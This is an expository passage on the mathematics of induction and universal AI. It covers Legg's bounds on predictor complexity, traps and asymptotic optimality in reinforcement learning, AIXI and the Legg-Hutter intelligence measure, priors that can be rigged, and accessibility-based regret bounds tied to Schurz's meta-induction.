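Belot also uses a topological notion of rarity, which corresponds to a game. Two players take turns to extend a string, each adding as many bits as they like. A set of infinite sequences is *meagre* if the second player can always force the resulting sequence to lie outside it. For any predictor, the set of sequences on which its error rate falls to zero is meagre. On every turn, the second player can double the string's length with bits that the predictor gets wrong, which brings the error rate to at least one half. Belot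 proves a similar result for computable predictors facing computable sequences.

Belot's results don't assume the uniform distribution that critics objected to in the averaging theorems. However, a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre. So Belot's results, like the averaging theorems, don't show how often a learner will encounter a sequence that it can't learn.

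### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, and Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that a short program cannot even learn all the reasonably simple ones. For any predictor, a sequence that defeats it can be generated by a program consisting of the predictor plus a few instructions to run it and output the opposite of each prediction. If those instructions take 100 bits, a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 10,100 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of at least 999,900 bits.

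This is close to the best possible result, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The predictor is given the number of programs of at most *n* bits that generate infinite sequences. At each step it runs all these programs in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then predicts with one that fits the data. Eventually the data rule out all the wrong sequences. Legg proves that such predictors are also hard to find. Above some level of complexity, which he estimates at around 1,000 bits, no mathematical proof can show that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level.

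A sequence's complexity doesn't reliably show whether it is hard to learn. A million random bits followed by 0s forever is a very complex sequence, but the rule "always predict 0" learns it. A sequence is hard in Legg's sense because of the time needed to compute it. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can generate the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. So this predictor can fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

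The predictor is no more practical. After *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which for *n* = 50 comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. Predictors that must answer within a second are much weaker, because each one fails on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to compute. Legg points out that his argument works for any measure of complexity, including ones that count time, provided that reversing a bit adds little complexity.

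### Doors that lock

The discussion so far covers only pure predictors, but agents that act can also make mistakes they can't undo. Suppose the two doors described earlier lock behind the agent. One leads to a reward at every later step and the other to a loss at every later step, and the two worlds differ in which door leads to the reward. As before, no policy gives the agent more than an even chance of choosing the right door in both worlds.

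A predictor with the same uncertainty loses almost nothing. If one world produces only 0s and the other only 1s, the predictor may get the first bit wrong, but then it knows which world it is in and gets the next 999 right. It sees the correct bit whatever it predicted, and its error doesn't affect later bits. The agent sees only the results of its own choice, and that choice may leave it unable to use what it has learned.

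Much of the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which agents learn from rewards, rules out such traps, usually by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in such a world can recover from any mistake, so it faces no real danger.

Another approach is to allow traps but weaken the standard of optimality. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the reward an agent can expect from now on with the most any policy could expect from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class, and *weakly* so if the gap averaged over time does. Under either definition, an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal,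 since no other policy would do better from there.

No deterministic agent can meet even this lenient standard across a class that contains all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a pair of worlds. Suppose each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 10%, and at each step the agent goes either up, for a reward of ½, or down, for no reward. An agent that goes down three times in a row loses at least 27% of the value it could have had, so a strongly optimal agent must at some point stop doing this for good. The second world is the same up to that point, but after it, three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every down, starting with the third. Because the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, it acts the same way in both and never discovers the larger reward. The weighted average of its future rewards is at most 0.5, while going down every time would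 give 0.81.

A weakly optimal agent can keep exploring, as long as it does so more and more rarely. But no deterministic program can be weakly optimal either, because a computable environment can give a reward of 1 for whichever action the program does not choose and 0 for the one it does.

Randomness helps with the hidden payment. An agent that explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t* does so about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and 14 times in the first million, and never stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. But no computer could run Inq,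 because its initial beliefs depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the same kind of optimality in smaller classes of environments, such as finite ones, for agents that act on favourable assumptions about which environment they are in.

### The price of trying everything

The drawback of this guarantee, as Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper, is that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up. Suppose an agent has tried something ten times without benefit. In some computable world that matches its experience so far, the eleventh try brings the highest possible reward forever. If the agent never tries again, it is not optimal in that world, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning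 applies to the twelfth try.

Some of those actions may be fatal. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. So with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a state where it no longer has a real opportunity to destroy itself, which the paper calls being "incapacitated". The theorem assumes that the agent can't get close to the highest reward forever in the true world, since an agent already doing so would have no reason to explore further.

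"Incapacitated" is a slightly loaded word, because it also covers an agent in a world where people have put guard rails around every cliff. The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes. But it does show that asymptotic optimality is a bad goal for an agent in a dangerous world. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle such questions.

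Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid the traps, which in the case of the two doors means already knowing which one is safe.

### What an opponent needs

Lattimore and Hutter reply to their own impossibility result by pointing out that an environment that defeats an agent by rewarding the opposite action is about as complex as the agent itself. It has to contain a copy of the agent, or something equivalent, and run it at every step on everything the agent has observed. Such environments would be a serious problem in a hostile world, but Lattimore and Hutter see little sign that the world in general is hostile. The law of gravity, for example, has a short description and does not depend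 on what an agent is about to do.

The reply is good, but it does not cover every case. A simple world can defeat a poor agent by accident. For example, the sequence 10101010…, which a mechanical clock could produce, defeats the majority rule without containing it. The reply is strongest for agents that are already powerful. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, any sequence that defeats it must be more complex than *n*. Legg's best predictors are themselves only slightly more complex than *n*, so an opponent needs about as much information as they contain. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related bound for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Another predictor can beat this learner only to the extent that that predictor's own program already contains information about the data.

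The locked-door example differs because neither of its two worlds contains the agent or needs any computing power. A poisonous mushroom is a similar trap, which follows from fixed laws of chemistry. People who avoid it usually do so because they were warned or because it resembles something known to be harmful. The claim that nature is not an opponent therefore answers the argument from reversed predictions but not the argument from traps. An answer to the argument from traps has to explain how an agent could have evidence about a danger before meeting it.

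### Games, markets and attackers

Opponents exist where other agents have something to gain. A chess player prepares for a particular rival's favourite openings. Traders who work out that a fund always buys on the last day of the month can buy the day before. A spammer can test drafts on a copy of a spam filter until one gets through. This weakens the claim that opponents are hard to build, since anyone who can query the agent or has a copy of it doesn't need to understand how it works. Lattimore and Hutter warn of an unlimited arms race in complexity when the opponent also learns.

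The standard defence is to randomise. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the opponent knows the rule a player follows, the player can lose every round. Tossing the coin wins half the rounds on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy, as long as the opponent can't see the toss before choosing. A computer's "random" numbers give the same protection only if the opponent doesn't know the seed that produces them.

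Randomising between two options can guarantee an agent a success rate of one half, but no more. Legg shows that a computable sequence can hold a randomised predictor to about chance if each bit is chosen by simulating the predictor and taking the bit it is less likely to predict. The same idea seems to answer a question left open by Lattimore and Hutter, who thought it unlikely that a program with access to random numbers could be weakly asymptotically optimal. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for the action the program is less likely to take and 0 for the other, the program's average reward stays near or below one half, while a better-informed agent could get 1 every time.

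An agent that guesses by tossing a coin also can't exploit patterns. On the sequence 10101010…, it is right half the time, while the alternating rule is always right. To do better than half, an agent has to look for regularities in its opponent's choices and act on them. Its own choices are then no longer random, so an opponent can start to predict them.

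## AIXI, a formal agent for all computable environments

The average of a hundred forecasters loses at most 6.6 bits more than the best of them, but this guarantee doesn't cover forecasters that aren't on the list. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, putting every computer program on the list. The resulting method, *Solomonoff induction*, eventually predicts any sequence a program can generate. AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, chooses its actions on the same principle. No computer can run either exactly, but they are useful as a limiting case because they remove all restrictions on time and memory, leaving only the choice of prior.

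### Every program is an expert

Infinitely many programs can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Solomonoff induction gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one.

These weights are also probabilities. If we write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, we produce a particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No complete program in the language can be the beginning of another, so we can't produce two programs at once, and the weights add up to at most 1. Ebtekar and colleagues define the predictor's probability for a string as the chance that a computer running a program randomly generated in this way prints something that begins with that string.

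Suppose the list has only two programs. One is 50 bits long and prints 0s forever, and the other is 60 bits long and prints a thousand 0s followed by 1s. After a thousand 0s, both have been right every time, so their weights are still 1,024 to 1, and the mixture gives another 0 a probability of about 99.9%. If the next bit is a 1, the mixture loses about 10 bits, the difference between the two program lengths. The first program's weight then falls to zero, and the mixture makes no more errors.

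The mixture's regret against any program is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the program's weight. For a program of *n* bits, the bound is *n* bits. The hundred forecasters were the case where *w* is one hundredth.

If a 100-bit program outputs a particular million-bit sequence, the mixture's total log loss on that sequence is therefore at most 100 bits. Always predicting "one half" would lose a million bits. If the program continues for another billion bits, the limit is still 100. The mixture also makes at most 100 wrong guesses, because it loses at least 1 bit whenever it assigns the wrong bit a higher probability. These limits hold even if the sequence looks irregular. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of every 74th binary digit of pi, which a person would find very hard to recognise.

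No predictor can expect to lose less than 1 bit per flip on a fair coin, so the mixture has no advantage there and loses about a million bits over a million flips. It can do better on a biased coin because some programs on the list output probabilities instead of definite bits. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecaster who knows this loses about 0.47 bits per flip, or about 469,000 bits over a million flips. The mixture loses at most that plus the length of a program that assigns heads a 90% probability on each flip.

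A single program can still predict a particular sequence better than the mixture does. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the simplest case, a sequence of all 0s. A program that predicts only 0s has no loss on this sequence, while the mixture has some loss because it always assigns some probability to a 1. The bound limits how much worse than the program the mixture can do.

Because the mixture includes every program, nobody can compute its predictions. Some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate the mixture by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. Reversing every prediction produces a sequence that defeats any computable predictor, but the sequence built this way against the mixture is not a counterexample to its guarantee. A program would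 have to compute the mixture's predictions to generate that sequence, so no program can, and the guarantee covers only sequences that programs generate.

### From prediction to action

AIXI replaces the programs that output sequences with programs that simulate environments, taking the agent's actions as input and returning observations and rewards. At every step, AIXI multiplies each environment's starting weight by the probability, under that environment, of everything observed so far, given the actions taken. It then averages each possible policy's future reward over the reweighted environments and takes the next action of the policy with the highest average. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

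AIXI's list contains every computable environment, including those that change over time and those where an agent can make mistakes it can't undo. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, point out that this class is much broader than those machine learning normally considers. They also explain that AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it values information only for the reward it may bring.

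Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and AIXI's current weights imply a one-in-five chance that an untried lever always gives 1 and a four-in-five chance that it always gives 0. With ten steps left, the familiar lever is worth 5 in total. Trying the new lever once, and going back if it gives 0, is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries it. With two steps left, the experiment is worth 0.8 and the familiar lever is worth 1, so AIXI stays with the familiar lever. This behaviour is sensible, but it depends on the one-in-five chance, which comes from AIXI's prior until it has relevant evidence.

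### The Legg and Hutter measure

The same weights can serve to score any agent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter begin from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in it. They require that no environment pay more than 1 in total, so that no single environment can swamp the rest by paying enormous rewards.

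Legg and Hutter compare some simple agents to show how the measure works. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in many environments. But it can't plan ahead. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only at the next reward rests, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and scores better. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, but suggest that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

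AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises exactly this average. But nobody can calculate the score, since Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is therefore not straightforward.

### The weights are the assumption

AIXI has the best average over all computable environments, but this doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. *Universal Intelligence* points out that the theorems don't apply, because its measure doesn't weight environments uniformly. AIXI's advantage therefore comes from the weights. Wolpert's formula multiplies the probability of each problem by the algorithm's performance on it, and AIXI is the agent that best fits one particular choice of probabilities.

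AIXI does no better than other agents at the two doors. If the program for the world with food on the left is 3 bits shorter than the program for the other world, AIXI gives the first world eight times the weight and goes left, so in the other world it falls into the pit. As Genewein and colleagues say, AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent gets a higher average reward under this prior.

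The 2007 paper left open whether some other theorem of this kind might limit the scores of *computable* agents. Such agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this by imagining a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some number of steps. The table is finite, so a program could contain it, and if later rewards have little weight, an agent that follows it scores almost as well as AIXI. Nobody could work out what to write in the table, so we learn little from the result about which agents we can build.

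Some papers also object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) as the reason for weighting them this way. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that the measure uses programs as questions rather than answers. Shorter answers may well be better, but longer programs pose harder questions, and an intelligence test arguably ought to give harder questions more weight. No test of this kind can keep increasing the weight with program length indefinitely, since the weights of infinitely many environments have to shrink towards zero if their total is finite.

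Hibbard also shows that the weights are easy to rig. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs, and choosing this machine amounts to choosing a programming language. We can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the game of chess and every ordinary program works only with 21 zeros in front of it. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. If Deep Blue earns nearly the full reward for chess, it gets nearly the highest possible score under these weights.

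Hibbard therefore tries a finite version of the measure. Its environments are *finite-state machines*, each with a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. No single environment can dominate, because the number of states is limited and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Physics seems to allow finite environments, since by one estimate Hibbard cites, the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information.

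This removes the bias towards particular environments, but a no-free-lunch result then applies. Hibbard proves that if environments never repeat a state, all agents have the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. Choose any state and action, and pair each environment that gives 0 for that action in that state with an otherwise identical environment that gives 1. The two behave alike until the agent takes that action there, so it is equally likely to do so in both. It never returns to the state, so it can't use what it learned there. Averaged over all such pairs, its reward at every step is one half.

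The ban on repeated states serves the same purpose as the ban on repeated queries in the search theorem. If states recurred, an agent could remember which actions had been rewarded. Hibbard argues that the actual universe never repeats a state either, because by the second law of thermodynamics some irreversible process is always happening. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. Equal weights over the machines do not reflect this resemblance, so past behaviour provides no information about future behaviour.

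Hibbard proposes constraining the weights again, by using only environments that are programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. In short programs of this kind, a small change in an action usually produces a small change in the result, so an agent can generalise from similar cases. Hibbard acknowledges that this biases the measure towards worlds like the physical one. That seems reasonable for a practical test, but an agent's score then reflects how well it does in worlds somewhat like ours, not in all possible worlds.

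### Priors that ruin an agent

The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction than for action. Switching machines raises the limit on a predictor's errors, like Kolmogorov complexity, by at most the length of a translator between the machines. This increase is negligible for a long sequence, but it can remove the guarantee for a short one. For example, if a machine's shortest program has 1,000 bits, the limit does not constrain the first 1,000 predictions.

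Leike and Hutter show that no similar limit exists for AIXI. They start with any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever. They then define a new prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, that gives this environment a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture a weight of 0.005.

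While AIXI keeps pulling the left lever, the punishing environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI remains about 99% sure that any departure from this policy will be punished. A departure is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward at every step. AIXI keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if the real environment contains no punishment and another lever would give a hundred times the reward.

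A predictor with the same lopsided prior would do only slightly worse. The original mixture still has a weight of 0.005, so the new predictor loses at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, more than the old one over the whole future. The predictor sees each bit whatever it predicted, so any mistaken belief that affects its predictions eventually increases its loss and is given less weight. AIXI's mistaken belief concerns an action that it never takes, so its observations never correct it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour. It can predict these almost perfectly while remaining permanently wrong about everything else.

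AIXI can even fail at prediction tasks if rewards depend on its guesses. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the policy and scores one third, while a coin flip would score one half. This does not happen if AIXI values only the next reward, because then a threat about later rewards has no effect. So an agent must value later rewards to climb the slide, but doing so also makes it vulnerable to an imaginary punishment.

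A different construction, the *indifference prior*, makes an agent's choices irrelevant. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and only its rewards in the first 100 steps count. On the rigged machine, every program begins with 100 extra bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the agent's action at that step for the other action. All settings of these bits are equally likely, so the environment receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter grant that this machine is unnatural, since it has no program of 100 bits or fewer, and that the argument fails on the same machine if the agent's later rewards also count.

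These results undermine the Legg and Hutter measure as an absolute scale. For any fixed version of the measure, some AIXI with a different reference machine scores close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. It is just as easy to rig the measure against a given AIXI, by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever.

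The other guarantees for AIXI are also weaker than they first seemed. Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property, because for each agent some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes all others. In 2007 *Universal Intelligence* cited a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. That theorem covers many narrower classes of environments, but Leike and Hutter point out that it doesn't cover the class of all computable ones.

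Leike and Hutter built the bad priors deliberately, so their example doesn't show that AIXI would behave this badly with a sensible reference machine. They suggest that a search for "natural" machines should exclude such priors, but "natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short translator lets it run an ordinary machine's programs and another short translator lets the ordinary machine run its programs. The dogmatic machine in the example can pass this test. It needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translator in the other direction has to describe the dogmatic policy, which takes very few bits if the policy is to do nothing. The proposal also needs an ordinary machine to start from, and that machine still has to be chosen. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, and found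 that the calculation has no solution.

The problem is less serious if the agent explores more than it would by following its prior alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the dogmatic example, the agent would ignore the threat about one time in a hundred and soon discover that nothing happens. Another agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible reward on average over time, whichever reference machine it uses. But Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take some actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

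### Later versions of the theory

Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt brought the theory together in a 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Ebtekar and colleagues have since generalised one of its regret bounds, making the choice of reference machine less arbitrary. They give the machine a second input containing everything the observer already has, such as a snapshot of the web. A program can then refer to the text of *Hamlet* by a short address instead of containing the whole play. If the observer has an interpreter for a better programming language, a program can use that too. A predictor then counts as "simple" if the observer could easily obtain it. This is a good answer for predictors, though it makes simplicity relative to the observer. It doesn't help with dogmatic priors, because the theorem concerns log loss on a sequence that the predictor can't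 influence.

Another line of work deals with AIXI's inability to represent itself. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. So when two AIXI agents play chess, each tries to model the other as a program, although neither agent is a program. AIXI also cannot consider itself part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a framework for several agents in which the class of possible environments can include other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, credit it with addressing both problems.

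AIXI and its earlier relatives are *model-based*, meaning they predict what the environment will do and use those predictions to plan. Much practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, and learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, a model-free agent that applies universal induction to these future rewards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is asymptotically ε-optimal, which means roughly that it ends up within any chosen small margin of the best possible performance. They prove the same for Self-AIXI, an existing relative of AIXI, without the special assumptions that earlier work needed. A universal agent therefore doesn't need an explicit model of the world, but AIQI still depends on universal induction and so isn't a practical algorithm.

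Some versions of AIXI are computable. One approach gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run, and others approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that the simplest of these need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily, and that this theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. However, they see a possible connection between the two, because a large model trained to predict text from the internet learns to compress a very broad range of data, which they regard as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction. Adding planning to such a predictor would give something closer to AIXI. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

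Making AIXI computable doesn't remove its dependence on the prior. AIXItl is a computable version with limits on running time and program length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, constructs a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. A deterministic computable version also loses AIXI's protection against environments that simulate the agent and reward the actions it doesn't take.

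## Whether experience or evolution can justify a preference for simplicity

AIXI's prior favours short programs. The obvious defence is that simple hypotheses have worked before, so we can expect them to work again.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument applies to this inference too, because learning which hypotheses to prefer is itself a learning problem. Suppose each problem is to label two objects 0 or 1, so its answer is 00, 01, 10 or 11. Call 00 and 11 simple, since they give both objects the same label. Even if the first two problems have simple answers, the third can have any of the four, two of which are simple. If all sequences of answers are equally likely, the chance that the third answer is simple is still one half.

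In general, suppose there are *N* problems, each with *n* inputs and *k* outputs, so each has kⁿ possible answers. After a learner has seen the complete answers to *m* of them, k^((N−m)n) sequences of answers remain possible. Each possible answer to the next problem occurs in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these. This follows from the original theorem if we number the possible answers and treat the whole sequence as one function from problem numbers to answer numbers.

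*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes a similar regress in the choice of formal methods. Any procedure for deciding whether a method is adequate must itself be chosen.

The defence from experience is also circular, as Hume pointed out. Someone who expects patterns to reverse could argue in the same way that her rule has always failed, so by her own rule it is about to succeed. Goldblum and colleagues collected evidence that real datasets have low complexity, but Ebtekar and colleagues don't accept it as an ultimate justification for the same reason.

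### Evolution on nineteen numbers

Evolution seems able to justify a preference for simplicity, since the earliest microbes knew almost nothing and some of their descendants learn very well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea on their example with the numbers from 0 to 18. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which inherits a function that maps every number in this range to a number in the same range. Each day all the creatures receive the same input, and only those whose output equals the input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

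If the starting population is uniform over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day, and one in 6,859 is left after three days. All the survivors give the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11, but this selection doesn't improve their chances on new inputs. Their outputs for 0 are still spread evenly over the 19 possibilities, so if the input on day four is 0, one in 19 survives, as on day one.

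Other starting populations do better or worse. Two of the functions that fit all three points were the line f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, and a cubic, f₂, which sends 0 to 9. The line belongs to a family of 361 lines and the cubic to a family of 361 cubics. In either family, two points determine the function. If the population starts with only these lines, every creature left after two days computes f₁, and they all survive days three and four. If it starts with only these cubics, every creature left after two days computes f₂, and they all survive day three but die on day four.

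The two populations have the same survival record until day four, so nobody could tell from that record which one was about to die out. Selection removes functions that have failed, but it doesn't favour one untested output over another, so any such preference has to be in the starting population.

Real evolution did not start from a uniform population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules on the early Earth could form simple computing devices, so functions with small circuits came up more often than others. This may well explain why living things generalise as they do, but it doesn't justify it. We can only infer early chemistry from present evidence, and that inference already relies on a preference for simple explanations. The explanation also works only if simple functions kept giving the right answers. If the right answers had followed f₂ from day four on, a population with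 a bias towards f₁ would have died.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Calling a hypothesis simple also can't justify preferring it, because we can choose a reference machine that gives short programs to whatever hypotheses we like. Ebtekar and colleagues instead favour predictors that the observer could easily obtain, which they call *accessible*. They call the information the observer already has the *information vantage point*.

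"Always predict 1" is accessible because it is short. A large neural network may be accessible too, if a short command downloads it. A program that contains next year's football results is not accessible to anyone now. In the example with 19 numbers, we can easily write a program that settles on f₁ after the first observation. A program that settled on f₂ that early would need built-in information equivalent to the other two observations.

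*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) had already suggested giving the predictor's computer an extra input that contains all prior knowledge. But a bigger store of information isn't always more useful. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. Some book there lists next year's football results, but directions to it would be about as long as the book itself.

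Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point with any rival. Let *q* be the observer's information, *x* the data and *p* the rival's code. Write M^q for the Solomonoff predictor with access to *q*, μ_p for the rival, and L for total log loss. Then

L(M^q, *x*) − L(μ_p, *x*) ≤ MI^q(*p* : *x*) + *c*,

where *c* depends only on the reference computer. The term MI^q(*p* : *x*) is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in *q*. It is defined as the number of bits by which M^q's loss on *x* would fall if M^q could also read *p*.

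The result follows from that definition because a predictor that can read *p* has a short program available, "run *p*", so it loses at most *c* bits more than the rival. Any advantage the rival has over M^q beyond those *c* bits is therefore one that M^q would gain by reading the rival's code.

If a rival predicts a million coin flips perfectly, its code must contain about a million bits of information about those flips. But a long program doesn't have to contain relevant information. If a rival's code consists of an ordinary method and ten million random digits unrelated to the data, earlier bounds based on code length would allow it an advantage of over ten million bits, while the new theorem allows it hardly any.

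Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably create the missing information. A program of *r* bits, even one that uses random numbers, produces rivals that on average contain at most about *r* bits of extra information about the data. Suppose 1,024 people toss coins to predict the winners of ten tennis matches. On average, one of them gets all ten right, and her list contains ten bits of information about the results. But nobody can pick out her list before the matches, and it takes ten bits to say which of the 1,024 it is.

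### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that no accessible rival has a much lower total log loss than M^q. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data. Because it doesn't assume that nature is regular, it answers Hume better than a record of past success does. It doesn't guarantee that M^q's predictions will be right. If the laws of physics changed tomorrow, M^q would probably fail badly. A predictor that foresaw the change would do better, but no such predictor is accessible, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

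The guarantee also depends on measuring performance by log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, M^q is wrong every time on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. On that sequence, at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time, though neither contains any special information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

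The constant *c* matters too. A reference computer with f₂ built in satisfies the same theorem with a different constant. Ebtekar and colleagues sensibly recommend that everyone agree on a minimal computer that keeps the constants small, and put everything else in *q*. But picking one answer out of 19 takes only about 4.2 bits, and even a small constant can exceed that. So the theorem does not by itself determine whether to answer 0 or 9.

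The theorem also doesn't settle how much weight past experience should have. Suppose the sun has risen on *n* mornings. If those mornings are part of the data on which we score the predictor, the probability it gives to no sunrise tomorrow shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because its total loss has to stay close to that of the rival predictor "the sun always rises". If the *n* mornings are instead only stored information and the scoring starts tomorrow, a program that predicts no sunrise tomorrow is also short, so the predictor's probability for no sunrise has to stay above some fixed positive number, however large *n* is. The theorem holds in both cases. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the first approach is better for keeping the total loss low over a lifetime, while the second limits the regret in each new episode separately.

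### Schurz's meta-induction

Ebtekar and colleagues take the idea of competing only with accessible methods from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. The idea has a precursor in the work of Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it will succeed if any method can. Sterkenburg explains that Reichenbach's attempt relied on a rule that works whenever the frequency of an event settles down to a limit, and that the attempt was not convincing.

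Schurz applies induction to methods instead of events. A *meta-inductivist* keeps a record of how well each available method has predicted, and gives more weight to those with better records. Wolpert introduces the idea with a simple rule that always copies the method with the best record so far. He presents its guarantee as holding for any sequence of results, but the rule can fail badly. Suppose method A is right on even days, method B is right on odd days, and the rule copies A when they are tied. On day one it copies A and is wrong. B is now ahead, so on day two the rule copies B and is wrong again. A is right that day, so the two are tied again and the pattern repeats. The rule is wrong every day, while A and B are each right half the time.

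Weighted averages, which are closer to what Schurz recommends, avoid this problem. If A and B each put 90% on their own guess, the weighted average described earlier has the same total log loss as either of them after every second day.

This strategy uses experience without circular reasoning, because its guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the future. A meta-inductivist who finds that scientists have predicted better than astrologers will follow the scientists, and will switch if the astrologers start to do better. But she can't conclude that the scientists will keep doing better.

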